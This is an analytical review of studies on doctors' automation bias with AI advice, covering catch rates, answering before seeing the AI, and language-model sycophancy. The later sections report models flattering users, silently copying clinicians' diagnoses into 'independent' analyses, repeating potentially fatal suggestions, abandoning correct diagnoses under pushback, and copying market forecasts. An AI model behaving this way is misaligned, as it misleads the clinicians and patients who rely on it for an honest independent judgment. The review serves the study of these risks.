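The last column is each group's catch rate. Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right, but the most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many of its errors as the least experienced. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could easily miss this difference. If its AI were wrong on 2% of mammograms and these rates held, average accuracy would be 78.5% for the inexperienced radiologists and 81.6% for the very experienced ones.

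### Doctors who answered first

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a true AI second opinion, with errors the AI made itself. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. After each answer, they saw the choice of an assistant called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The study invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

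With CORA, the 46 doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of them did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They adopted CORA's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when CORA was wrong and they were right.

The catch rate can also be calculated from the published counts. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of those, the doctors had the right answer before they saw its advice, and they kept it in 31. In the other 44, they started out wrong and stayed wrong. Their catch rate therefore fell from 52% to 34% while their overall accuracy rose by almost 12 points, a pattern similar to the earlier worked example.

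Unlike in that example, the doctors' errors overlapped with the AI's even before they saw its advice. Working alone, they were right on 71% of all questions but on only 52% of the ones CORA got wrong. The correlation between their errors and CORA's rose from about 0.15 to 0.49 after they saw its advice.

Doctors were much more likely to keep their own right answer when they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's wrong one (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought at least one did (8 of 23). Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the evidence that would settle the question. That is plausible, but the doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and some may have called a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. The numbers are also small.

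Reviewers can gain much more from an AI that is nearly always right when it disagrees with them. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could revise their own. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When the AI disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 79% of the time, and were right in 96% of those cases. When they overruled it, they were right only 32% of the time. Professors accepted the AI's answer less often (66%) than junior doctors (80%).

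### What the 7% in the pathology study means

With a less reliable AI, doctors' changes of mind can do more harm than good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

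An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share, because one method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% to be reliable. In 67 of the 560 estimates they made with the AI's help, the experts moved across the 25% line to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 made a right answer wrong. The study's reported automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 divided by the 560.

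The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, not the rate at which experts gave in to wrong advice. In most of the 560, the expert can't have given up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI, because either the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong alone. To find the rate, we would divide by the number of cases in which the AI was wrong and the expert had been right alone. If there were 100 such cases, the experts would have given up the right answer in 38% of them. The experts were looking at images from public datasets and nobody's treatment depended on their estimates, so the 7% is not a share of patients either, although a report quoted in The Pathologist, a trade magazine, states that it "represents real patients receiving wrong answers".

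Even with the right denominator, the AI might not be responsible for every reversal. The experts had given their first estimates two weeks earlier, and they didn't have to remember or defend them when they saw the AI's figure and estimated again. People estimating tumour cells by eye won't always give the same figure twice, so some would have crossed the 25% line anyway. No group repeated the task without the AI, so we can't tell how many. The ear study is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because 33 of the 46 correct diagnoses that its clinicians abandoned matched the AI's.

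The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI, even though the harmful moves outnumbered the helpful ones. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. An AI can bring most estimates closer to the truth and still move some of them across a threshold that matters for treatment.

The experts made half of their estimates in each round against a ten-second countdown. They abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance. There is firmer evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when hurried. On a variant of the weight on advice that always falls between 0 and 1, they averaged 0.54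 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

### Patients' outcomes as evidence against the AI

In practice, doctors can also find out that an AI is wrong by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used two experiments, with a total of 223 people who said they were doctors, to test whether this works. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the participant saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered, so here too the AI gave a first opinion.

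In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, regardless of whether they were labeled "highly sensitive". But participants gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others, who would have benefited just as much. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. On average, they overrated it for the "highly sensitive" patients, at 69.5, and were about right for the others, at 51, despite having undertreated them.

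In the second experiment, with 118 participants, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. So the correct rating for the drug was 0, but participants rated it 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

The AI's labels had influenced which evidence the participants saw. In the second experiment, they treated an average of 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of those recovered, so the drug seemed to work. To discover that it didn't, they needed to compare these patients with untreated ones, but they had left only six or seven untreated. They treated far fewer of the "less sensitive" patients, which gave them a better comparison group, and their rating of the drug was closer to the truth, though still much too high. This casts doubt on the idea that feedback will teach people to use AI well, because someone who follows an AI's advice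 may never see what would have happened otherwise.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial and that some deference was reasonable. The participants knew nothing about the disease or how well the AI had been tested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This excuses the participants' early decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing whether each of 60 patients recovered.

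### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

Some of this may be ordinary deference to a colleague's opinion. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) reported on a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and followed its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. In an earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors received correct advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist, and rated its quality higher when it was labelled as AI advice.

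These results cast doubt on whether labelling advice as AI-generated would make doctors more cautious. They don't show whether doctors spot bad advice equally well from both sources, because an overall adoption rate combines good and bad advice, and the X-ray experiment used no wrong advice. Even if doctors defer equally to both, the AI could do more harm, because a single model may give the same wrong answer in many hospitals at once.

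### Do planted errors exaggerate the harm?

The falls in average accuracy exaggerate the harm to expect in practice, because the experimenters planted so many errors. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of one group's cases, and Dratsch and colleagues put them in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. CORA, whose errors were not planted, was wrong 12.5% of the time. If a wrong recommendation lowers accuracy by 28 points on the cases where it occurs, an AI that is wrong on one case in twenty lowers the average by only 1.4 points. Its help on the other nineteen could easily outweigh that loss.

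Planted errors also tend to fall on cases that doctors can solve. Qazi and colleagues' trial registration, as listed on MedPath, specified errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. A real AI's mistakes are more likely to fall on hard cases, which many doctors would have got wrong anyway. In nearly half of the decisions where CORA was wrong, for example, the doctors had been wrong before they saw its advice, so the advice can't have caused those mistakes.

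But this also means that experiments with planted errors may overestimate how often doctors catch the AI's mistakes. If real errors fall on harder cases, doctors will catch fewer of them, whether or not the AI influences their judgment. The catch rates from the three studies that allow an estimate are consistent with this, but the tasks differed so much that the comparison is only suggestive.

| Study | How often the AI was wrong | Did doctors answer first? | Catch rate |
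|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases, planted | No | About 62% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms, planted | No | 20% to 46%, by experience |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% of decisions, the AI's own errors | Yes | 34% |

The first figure is an estimate for the first-choice diagnosis. It again assumes that the doctors with flawed advice did as well as the others on the unaltered cases. The last row also shows that doctors who answer first don't always have a high catch rate. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly and found no significant difference in doctors' overall diagnostic scores.

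The AI's high error rates in these experiments could make doctors look more vigilant than they would be in practice. A doctor who notices that one recommendation cites a test nobody ran has good reason to distrust the next five, but a doctor whose AI has been right in the last two hundred cases has much less reason to check it and will be less practised at checking. None of these experiments ran long enough to test this, or to show whether doctors who use AI for years lose the skill to catch its errors.

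Doctors in a real clinic can also examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, which these experiments didn't allow, but they still miss errors. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The software was far simpler than a language model, but the study involved real patients and errors that the software itself had made.

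## Does it help to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's?

Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing an AI's are only somewhat less likely to follow its mistakes. Answering first protects the initial answer, which the AI can't have influenced, much better than the final one. In most of the experiments described so far, doctors saw the AI's advice together with the case, so asking them to answer first is an obvious remedy. It is also easy to implement, since software can hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has entered one.

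### Why the order might matter

A reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's answer can't anchor on it while examining the case. Seeing the answer can also change what people look at. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Without the AI, the history helped more in cases where it had more to add. With the AI, it helped less in those cases. Some loss of interest in the history is rational, because the AI makes the image more informative, but the loss was about 2.6 times what a Bayesian calculation could justify. The radiologists worked just as actively with the AI, but they engaged less with the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction.

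Recording an answer also gives reviewers a view to defend. Changing it means admitting a mistake, which people dislike, so they will probably be slower to give up their answer, whether it is right or wrong.

A reviewer who has already put effort into a first answer can check the AI's reasoning against the case fairly easily, but may not want to reopen a case that felt finished.

Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found that doctors were most accurate when they made an initial diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, less accurate when they saw the advice alongside the case, and least accurate with no AI. Compared with doctors who saw the advice alongside the case, those who answered first also examined the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling right advice from wrong. This is good evidence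 for answering first because it shows that doctors' judgment improved, not just that they moved more or less toward the AI's answer. But the doctors had to think aloud during the study, which may have made all of them more careful than they would be in a clinic.

### A trial of both orders

Everett and colleagues published the final version of their trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2026. Seventy American doctors, almost all in internal medicine and just over half still in training, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so the answers could not have been in GPT-4's training data. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Other doctors scored the answers on a 19-point rubric without knowing which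 group they came from.

The researchers customised GPT-4 with written instructions. It analysed each case, then produced a table comparing its view with the doctor's, listing points of agreement and criticisms of each diagnosis. The 43 doctors in the second-opinion group answered using ordinary resources before seeing any of its output, while the 27 in the first-opinion group could use the AI from the start. Both groups could then discuss the case with it.

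| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors with the AI second | 82% |
| Doctors with the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors who had the AI first scored 3 points higher than those who had it as a second opinion, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of the second opinion to 7.6 points in favour of having the AI first. The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who had the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The groups did about equally well at listing evidence.

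After doctors in the second-opinion group read the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, all but one of them by a single point out of four. The number of perfect scores rose from 61 to 88.

The 75% in the table comes from this group's first answers, not from a separate group of doctors. Some of the rise to 82% could therefore be due to looking at the case twice, since nobody took a second look without the AI. The figure for the AI alone is also less exact than it seems. It rests on 30 answers, and the paper gives it as 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. (The discussion gives a median of 89.5%, which may be where the 90% comes from.)

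### Why the higher score doesn't show better judgment

Because the AI alone scored highest, doctors could have raised their scores simply by copying it. Suppose doctors who score 75% alone copied the AI's whole answer on a random share of cases:

average score = 75% + share copied × (87% − 75%)

The doctors would average 82% by copying the AI's answer on 58% of cases and 85% by copying it on 83%. They didn't necessarily do this, but the scores could mean either that doctors deferred more when the AI went first or that seeing its ideas early helped them reason better.

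To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how each group did when the AI was wrong. The trial had no planted errors, and an average score combines the cases where the AI helped the doctors with the cases where it misled them. If the AI had been worse than the doctors, the same deference would have lowered their scores.

The two groups may not have received equally good advice either, because the AI in the second-opinion group received the doctors' answers along with the case, and those answers sometimes influenced its advice.

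### Do people defer more when the AI goes first?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured deference more directly. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, and 153 primary care doctors to name a wider range of skin diseases. Each person saw 12 images. The AI was wrong on two images for the public and on two or three for the doctors. Everyone answered twice, to equalise effort. One group answered alone and then with the AI, and the other answered with the AI and then with the AI's answer hidden.

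Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's answer made no significant difference to their final accuracy, among either the public or the doctors. People were classed as "deferential" if they were right on some images where the AI was right but on none where it was wrong. Among the public, the share of deferential people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when they saw the AI's answer first, but this difference was not significant. Among the doctors, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, for those who read explanations written by a language model.

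*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. I think this conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The measure of deference depends on two or three images per person, and the task was very hard. Without the AI, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a doctor who ignored the AI completely would still miss two images in a row 78% of the time, and could then count as deferential. This affects both orders, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes the measure noisy. The doctors' apparent resilience to wrong advice, which the announcement emphasises, may also partly reflect how few right answers they had to lose.

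Answering first did not protect members of the public from bad advice. When the AI was wrong about an image, people who had already answered on their own became 15 points less accurate after seeing only the AI's answer, and 21 points less accurate when a language model also explained it.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that answering first slightly reduced experts' agreement with an AI. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own. The final diagnoses matched the AI's 91% of the time in the first group and 89% in the second. Both figures are high because most findings were clearly absent from most X-rays. When the AI reported that a finding was present, the radiologists agreed 71% of the time if they had seen its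 answer from the start and 65% if they had answered first.

The software's design allowed a sharper test, because it put a red triangle next to any finding that the AI rated at 60% confidence or higher. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look much alike on an X-ray, so a sudden jump in how often radiologists reported them must be mostly due to the triangle. The jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start and 11 for those who answered first. Answering first therefore cut the triangle's influence by about half.

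Answering first also seemed to help when the AI was wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, which have the most certain right answers, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, at 94% compared with 96%. With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance.

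### Is it the commitment or the pause that helps?

Answering first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people's quick judgments to make them think harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw it immediately or had no AI.

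On questions the AI got wrong, participants working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its suggestion immediately and 27% for those with a forcing function. Forcing people to think therefore prevented a little under half of the drop in accuracy on these questions. It made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions, because the AI was usually right.

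The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another. Recording an answer first may have helped only because it gave people time to think, as a 30-second wait also did. The experiment was too small to show whether committing to an answer adds anything beyond that time.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric assessments of violence risk. The methods failed especially with people who have a low "need for cognition", meaning they don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that people with a high need for cognition gained more from forcing, although both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on another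 method, which gives people only part of the AI's explanation so they have to work out the rest. People given partial explanations relied on wrong suggestions less than people given none, but more than people given full ones.

### Time, dislike and stubbornness

Answering first doesn't add much time. The veterinary radiologists averaged about three minutes per X-ray in either order. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors averaged 688 seconds per case with the AI second and 631 with it first, but the difference wasn't significant. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors in the second-opinion group who hadn't followed the instructions.

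Users may dislike the extra step. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the forcing functions more complex, and when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists rated the AI less useful if they answered first. But in Everett and colleagues' trial, about 95% of doctors in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work, although people who volunteer for a study of AI probably like it more than most.

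Stubbornness seems to me the most serious drawback. After seeing the AI's assessment, the radiologists who had answered first changed only 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with it, even though I estimate that the AI was right in about two-thirds of those disagreements. Each finding was either present or absent, so whenever a radiologist and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They disagreed on about 12% of findings, and the AI was about 4 percentage points more accurate overall (94% compared with 90%). So only the AI was right on about 8% of all findings, and only the radiologist was right on about 4%.

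That protects the catch rate but leaves little point in consulting the AI. These radiologists were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so answering first may have made them less open to a colleague's input too.

This could be worse for senior experts. *The Devil's Advocate*, which draws on an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (doctors who specialise in physical rehabilitation), argues that late advice makes a contradiction more obvious. Senior experts may then see the contradiction as a threat to their professional identity, because their standing depends on making their own decisions.

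Reviewers might also put little effort into a first answer if they know that the AI's is coming. There was no sign of this in Everett and colleagues' trial. The doctors' first answers scored 75%, almost the same as the median of 74% in an earlier study where doctors worked on the same cases with only ordinary resources. But the trial lasted an hour, and a reviewer who does this every day might start typing the first thing that comes to mind.

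### What happens once the AI's answer appears

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) compared judgments people made before and after seeing an AI's answer. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated the probability of each defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI also gave a verdict on each case, and its verdict on the last one contradicted the evidence. Half the participants gave their judgment before they saw the AI's verdict, while the other half saw the verdict first and gave their judgment once it was hidden.

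In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's verdict. This large benefit did not last. When the people who had judged first saw the AI's verdict and had to confirm or modify it, only 43% ended with the right answer, compared with 34% at the same step for those who saw the AI first. That difference was not significant.

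Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong verdict, while 32 settled on "medium". Seeing the verdict may have made some of them doubt a sound answer without persuading them that the AI was right. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. People who judged first again gave better initial judgments on the three cases the AI got wrong. But after they saw its verdicts, 31% of them got all three right, compared with 30% of the people who saw the verdicts first.

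The table compares catch rates from the three studies that report how people did on the AI's errors in both orders.

| Study | Without seeing the AI's answer | Answered first, then saw it | Saw it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 49% | 27% (average of three forcing functions) | 8% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 66% | 43% | 34% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Not reported | 66% | 62% |

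In all three studies, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer caught more of its errors than people who saw it first. But where a study also tested people who never saw the AI's answer, those people caught far more errors than the ones who answered first.

The way reviewers enter their final answer in the software may explain some of the variation. Agudo and colleagues' participants finished by confirming or modifying the AI's verdict, so they had to overrule it to keep their own. The veterinary radiologists finished by revising their own diagnoses, and could keep them by doing nothing. They were also experts, so the difference can't be attributed to the software alone, but it would be easy to test whether reviewers keep more of their correct answers when their own answer is the default.

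Committing to an answer first can't help when the reviewer would have made the same error as the AI anyway. In the study by Agudo and colleagues, a third of participants were wrong about the last case before they saw the AI's verdict.

Committing to an answer first always leaves a record of it. A hospital that keeps doctors' first answers can later count how many correct ones they abandoned, and can ask a colleague to review any case where a doctor switched to the AI's answer. An organization can also use the first answer without ever showing the reviewer the AI's, as in the schemes Berger and colleagues studied.

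## Does the AI give an opinion of its own, or return the user's?

When reviewers answer before consulting an AI, it can't influence their initial answer, but they can still bias its opinion by telling it what they think. People seeking a second opinion often do this, and the chatbot's reply tends to lean toward their conclusion. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right. A second opinion that partly copies the first is weak evidence that the first was right, and it is less likely to expose a mistake.

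### How the user's view gets into the answer

A chatbot generates each reply from all the text in the conversation. If a doctor describes a patient and adds "I think it's pneumonia", that opinion becomes part of the input, just like the patient's temperature, and affects which replies are likely. An instruction to ignore the opinion doesn't remove it from the input. Some influence is reasonable, because a competent doctor's opinion is evidence about the diagnosis. It becomes a problem when the model gives the opinion more weight than it deserves.

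Many researchers think that training on human approval encourages models to agree with users. Developers ask people to compare a model's replies, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people's ratings can favour agreement even when the agreeable reply is no more truthful.

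Their own experiments support this. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had a simulated user argue repeatedly against its answers to factual questions. Under this pressure, the model was right 59.6% of the time with no special instructions, 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when told to put agreement first. But people who used these versions rated the accurate one less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They didn't rate the most agreeable version significantly above the ordinary one, so agreement may increase approval only up to a point.

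### Doctors' own diagnoses, returned to them

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI received the second-opinion group's answers along with each case, but was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. During the sessions, one of the researchers noticed that it didn't always seem to do so. After the trial, the team checked this in a sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group, drawn from two of the six patient histories.

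The researchers counted how often the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three diagnoses that doctors in the second-opinion group had written on their own. When the AI had seen those diagnoses, it included all three in 48% of cases. The researchers then checked the second-opinion doctors' diagnoses against the AI's output from the first-opinion group, where it had not seen them, and found all three in only 3% of cases. The 3% therefore measures how often the AI would have matched the second-opinion doctors by coincidence. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% when the AI had seen the doctors' answers and 24% when it had not.

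With 29 cases in each group, 3% is a single case. The AI also listed five diagnoses to the doctors' three, so it could repeat all of theirs and still add two more. The overlap means that doctors had less reason to be reassured by the AI's agreement than they might have thought, but it doesn't show that the AI dropped a better diagnosis. The AI's comparison table showed whether each diagnosis came from the doctor, the AI or both, and "both" would look like two independent judgments even if the AI had copied the doctor's diagnosis.

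Several of the same researchers then ran a much larger test. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the trial's cases with GPT-4o, using 67 sets of real doctors' answers and running the model 20 times for each set. At least three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in 8.3% of GPT-4o's answers when the prompt contained only the case, and in 79.4% when it also contained the doctor's answers.

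Lopez and colleagues tested whether this made the model's answers better or worse, using 61 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. They ran eight models, some at several levels of "reasoning" (how much working the model does before it answers), for 21 versions in all. Each version analysed every case first without outside input, then with an expert's next steps and list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one. For the third analysis, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis from the list and replaced the expert's next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

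When given the expert's list, the models included the right diagnosis in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this gain must be copying, since the expert's list contained the right answer. When given the flawed list, they included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. The drop ranged from zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

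The flawed list is the better test of a second opinion, because doctors most need the AI to suggest the right diagnosis when they haven't thought of it themselves. GPT-5 without reasoning suggested it 75.5% of the time when it worked alone and 65.1% when it had seen the flawed list. So a model can be a weaker check on a doctor if it sees the doctor's answer first, and the same can happen when a doctor checks an AI.

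The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Other clinicians had rated how much harm each of the inexperienced doctor's suggested next steps could do. Of the steps they rated potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues distinguish this silent copying from ordinary sycophancy. A user can see when a chatbot says "you're right", but can't easily tell that an item in its "independent" list came from their own message.

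They also had a simulated doctor argue with the model after it had picked a final diagnosis. The doctor argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
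| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time, so the doctor could learn almost nothing from its eventual agreement. The reasoning version of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, almost always kept its opinion, and did so nearly as often when the doctor's argument was good as when it was bad. Of the four models, GPT-5 without reasoning was the most sensitive to who was right, but it still gave up nearly half of its correct diagnoses. The effect of the doctor giving reasons varied by model. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses more often when the doctor gave reasons (46%, compared with 17% without), while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted them more often when the doctor gave none (74%, compared with 43% with reasons).

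### Forecasts that resemble the market price

Models can lean just as heavily on a number. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting, includes questions that also have a forecast on a prediction market or forecasting site. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, models in the benchmark's tournament receive the current market forecast along with these questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that several models simply copy it. The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it received, and 26 of its 122 predictions matched them exactly. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison.)

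Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that a forecaster who submitted the supplied price unchanged would score 70.9 on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering "50%" scores 50. The benchmark's own models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Almost all their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price, and they would have done slightly better by copying it exactly.

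Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price they had been given. None beat it by enough to rule out luck, given how many entries there were. The two that came closest were a panel of elite human "superforecasters", who had also seen the price, and an AI system called Cassi. Cassi had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

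A close match with the market doesn't prove that a model copied it. Good forecasters often end up near the market price, and Dominus notes that outside teams don't publish their prompts and may have looked up a more recent price. Relying on the price is also sensible, because it pools the judgment of many people. A model might give one user's guess much less weight. But someone who pastes in the market price and asks for a second opinion may get little more than the price back.

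### Thirty decisions with a sycophantic adviser

In a study with about 1,500 Americans and 30 different decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that chatbots moved people away from the choice they were already leaning toward. If chatbots lean toward what their users think, we might expect them to push people further toward that choice.

Each participant faced ten of the decisions. Some had a right answer, such as calculating a tax bill, while others depended on the participant's preferences, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then made about a third of the decisions without an AI. Before making another third, they chatted for around three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, set up to resemble an ordinary consumer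 chatbot. For the rest, they chatted with a version that was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Each chat opened with an editable message that described the decision and told the chatbot the participant's leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and in all 30 tasks it tended to agree with participants and flatter them. To see how this affected people's choices, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choice of participants who had leaned toward a higher number with that of participants who had leaned toward a lower one. A chatbot that reinforced people's leanings would have widened the gap between these averages.

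| | Share of arguments supporting the user | Gap between the two groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with both groups moving toward the middle by about the same amount. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about as wide as it would have been without a chat.

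Conlon and Schwardmann had also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, and 82% expected it to widen the gap. These experts had just been asked how sycophantic they thought the chatbot would be, which may have steered them toward that answer. Three of the decisions were yes-or-no choices, where anything that makes people less predictable automatically narrows the gap. The fairest comparison with the experts' predictions therefore uses participants' certainty about these decisions instead of the choices themselves. On that measure, the convergence was 0.13 standard deviations rather than 0.22, which is still the opposite of what most of the experts predicted.

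The result doesn't seem to depend on an unusually blunt chatbot. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading consumer products in September 2026. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, though about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. There has been no clear trend since 2024. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, which fits Naveed and Fain's finding that users dislike a chatbot that agrees less than usual but don't favor one that agrees more.

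### Can users correct for the slant?

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chats and allowed for the flattery. A sycophantic chatbot still conveys facts and some counterarguments, and people used to chatbots expect them to be agreeable. On this account, ordinary sycophancy does little harm because users already discount it, but the more sycophantic version had an effect because it went beyond what they were used to.

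Suppose a doctor is 50% sure of a diagnosis and consults an AI. If the AI hasn't seen the doctor's diagnosis, it agrees with 90% of right diagnoses and 10% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, its agreement should then raise the doctor's confidence to 90%, and its disagreement should lower it to 10%.

Now suppose the AI sees the doctor's diagnosis first and agrees in half the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. It then agrees with 95% of right diagnoses and 55% of wrong ones. A doctor who knows this can avoid being misled by letting agreement raise their confidence only to 63%. Disagreement should still lower it to 10%, because the AI remains nine times as likely to disagree with a wrong diagnosis as with a right one.

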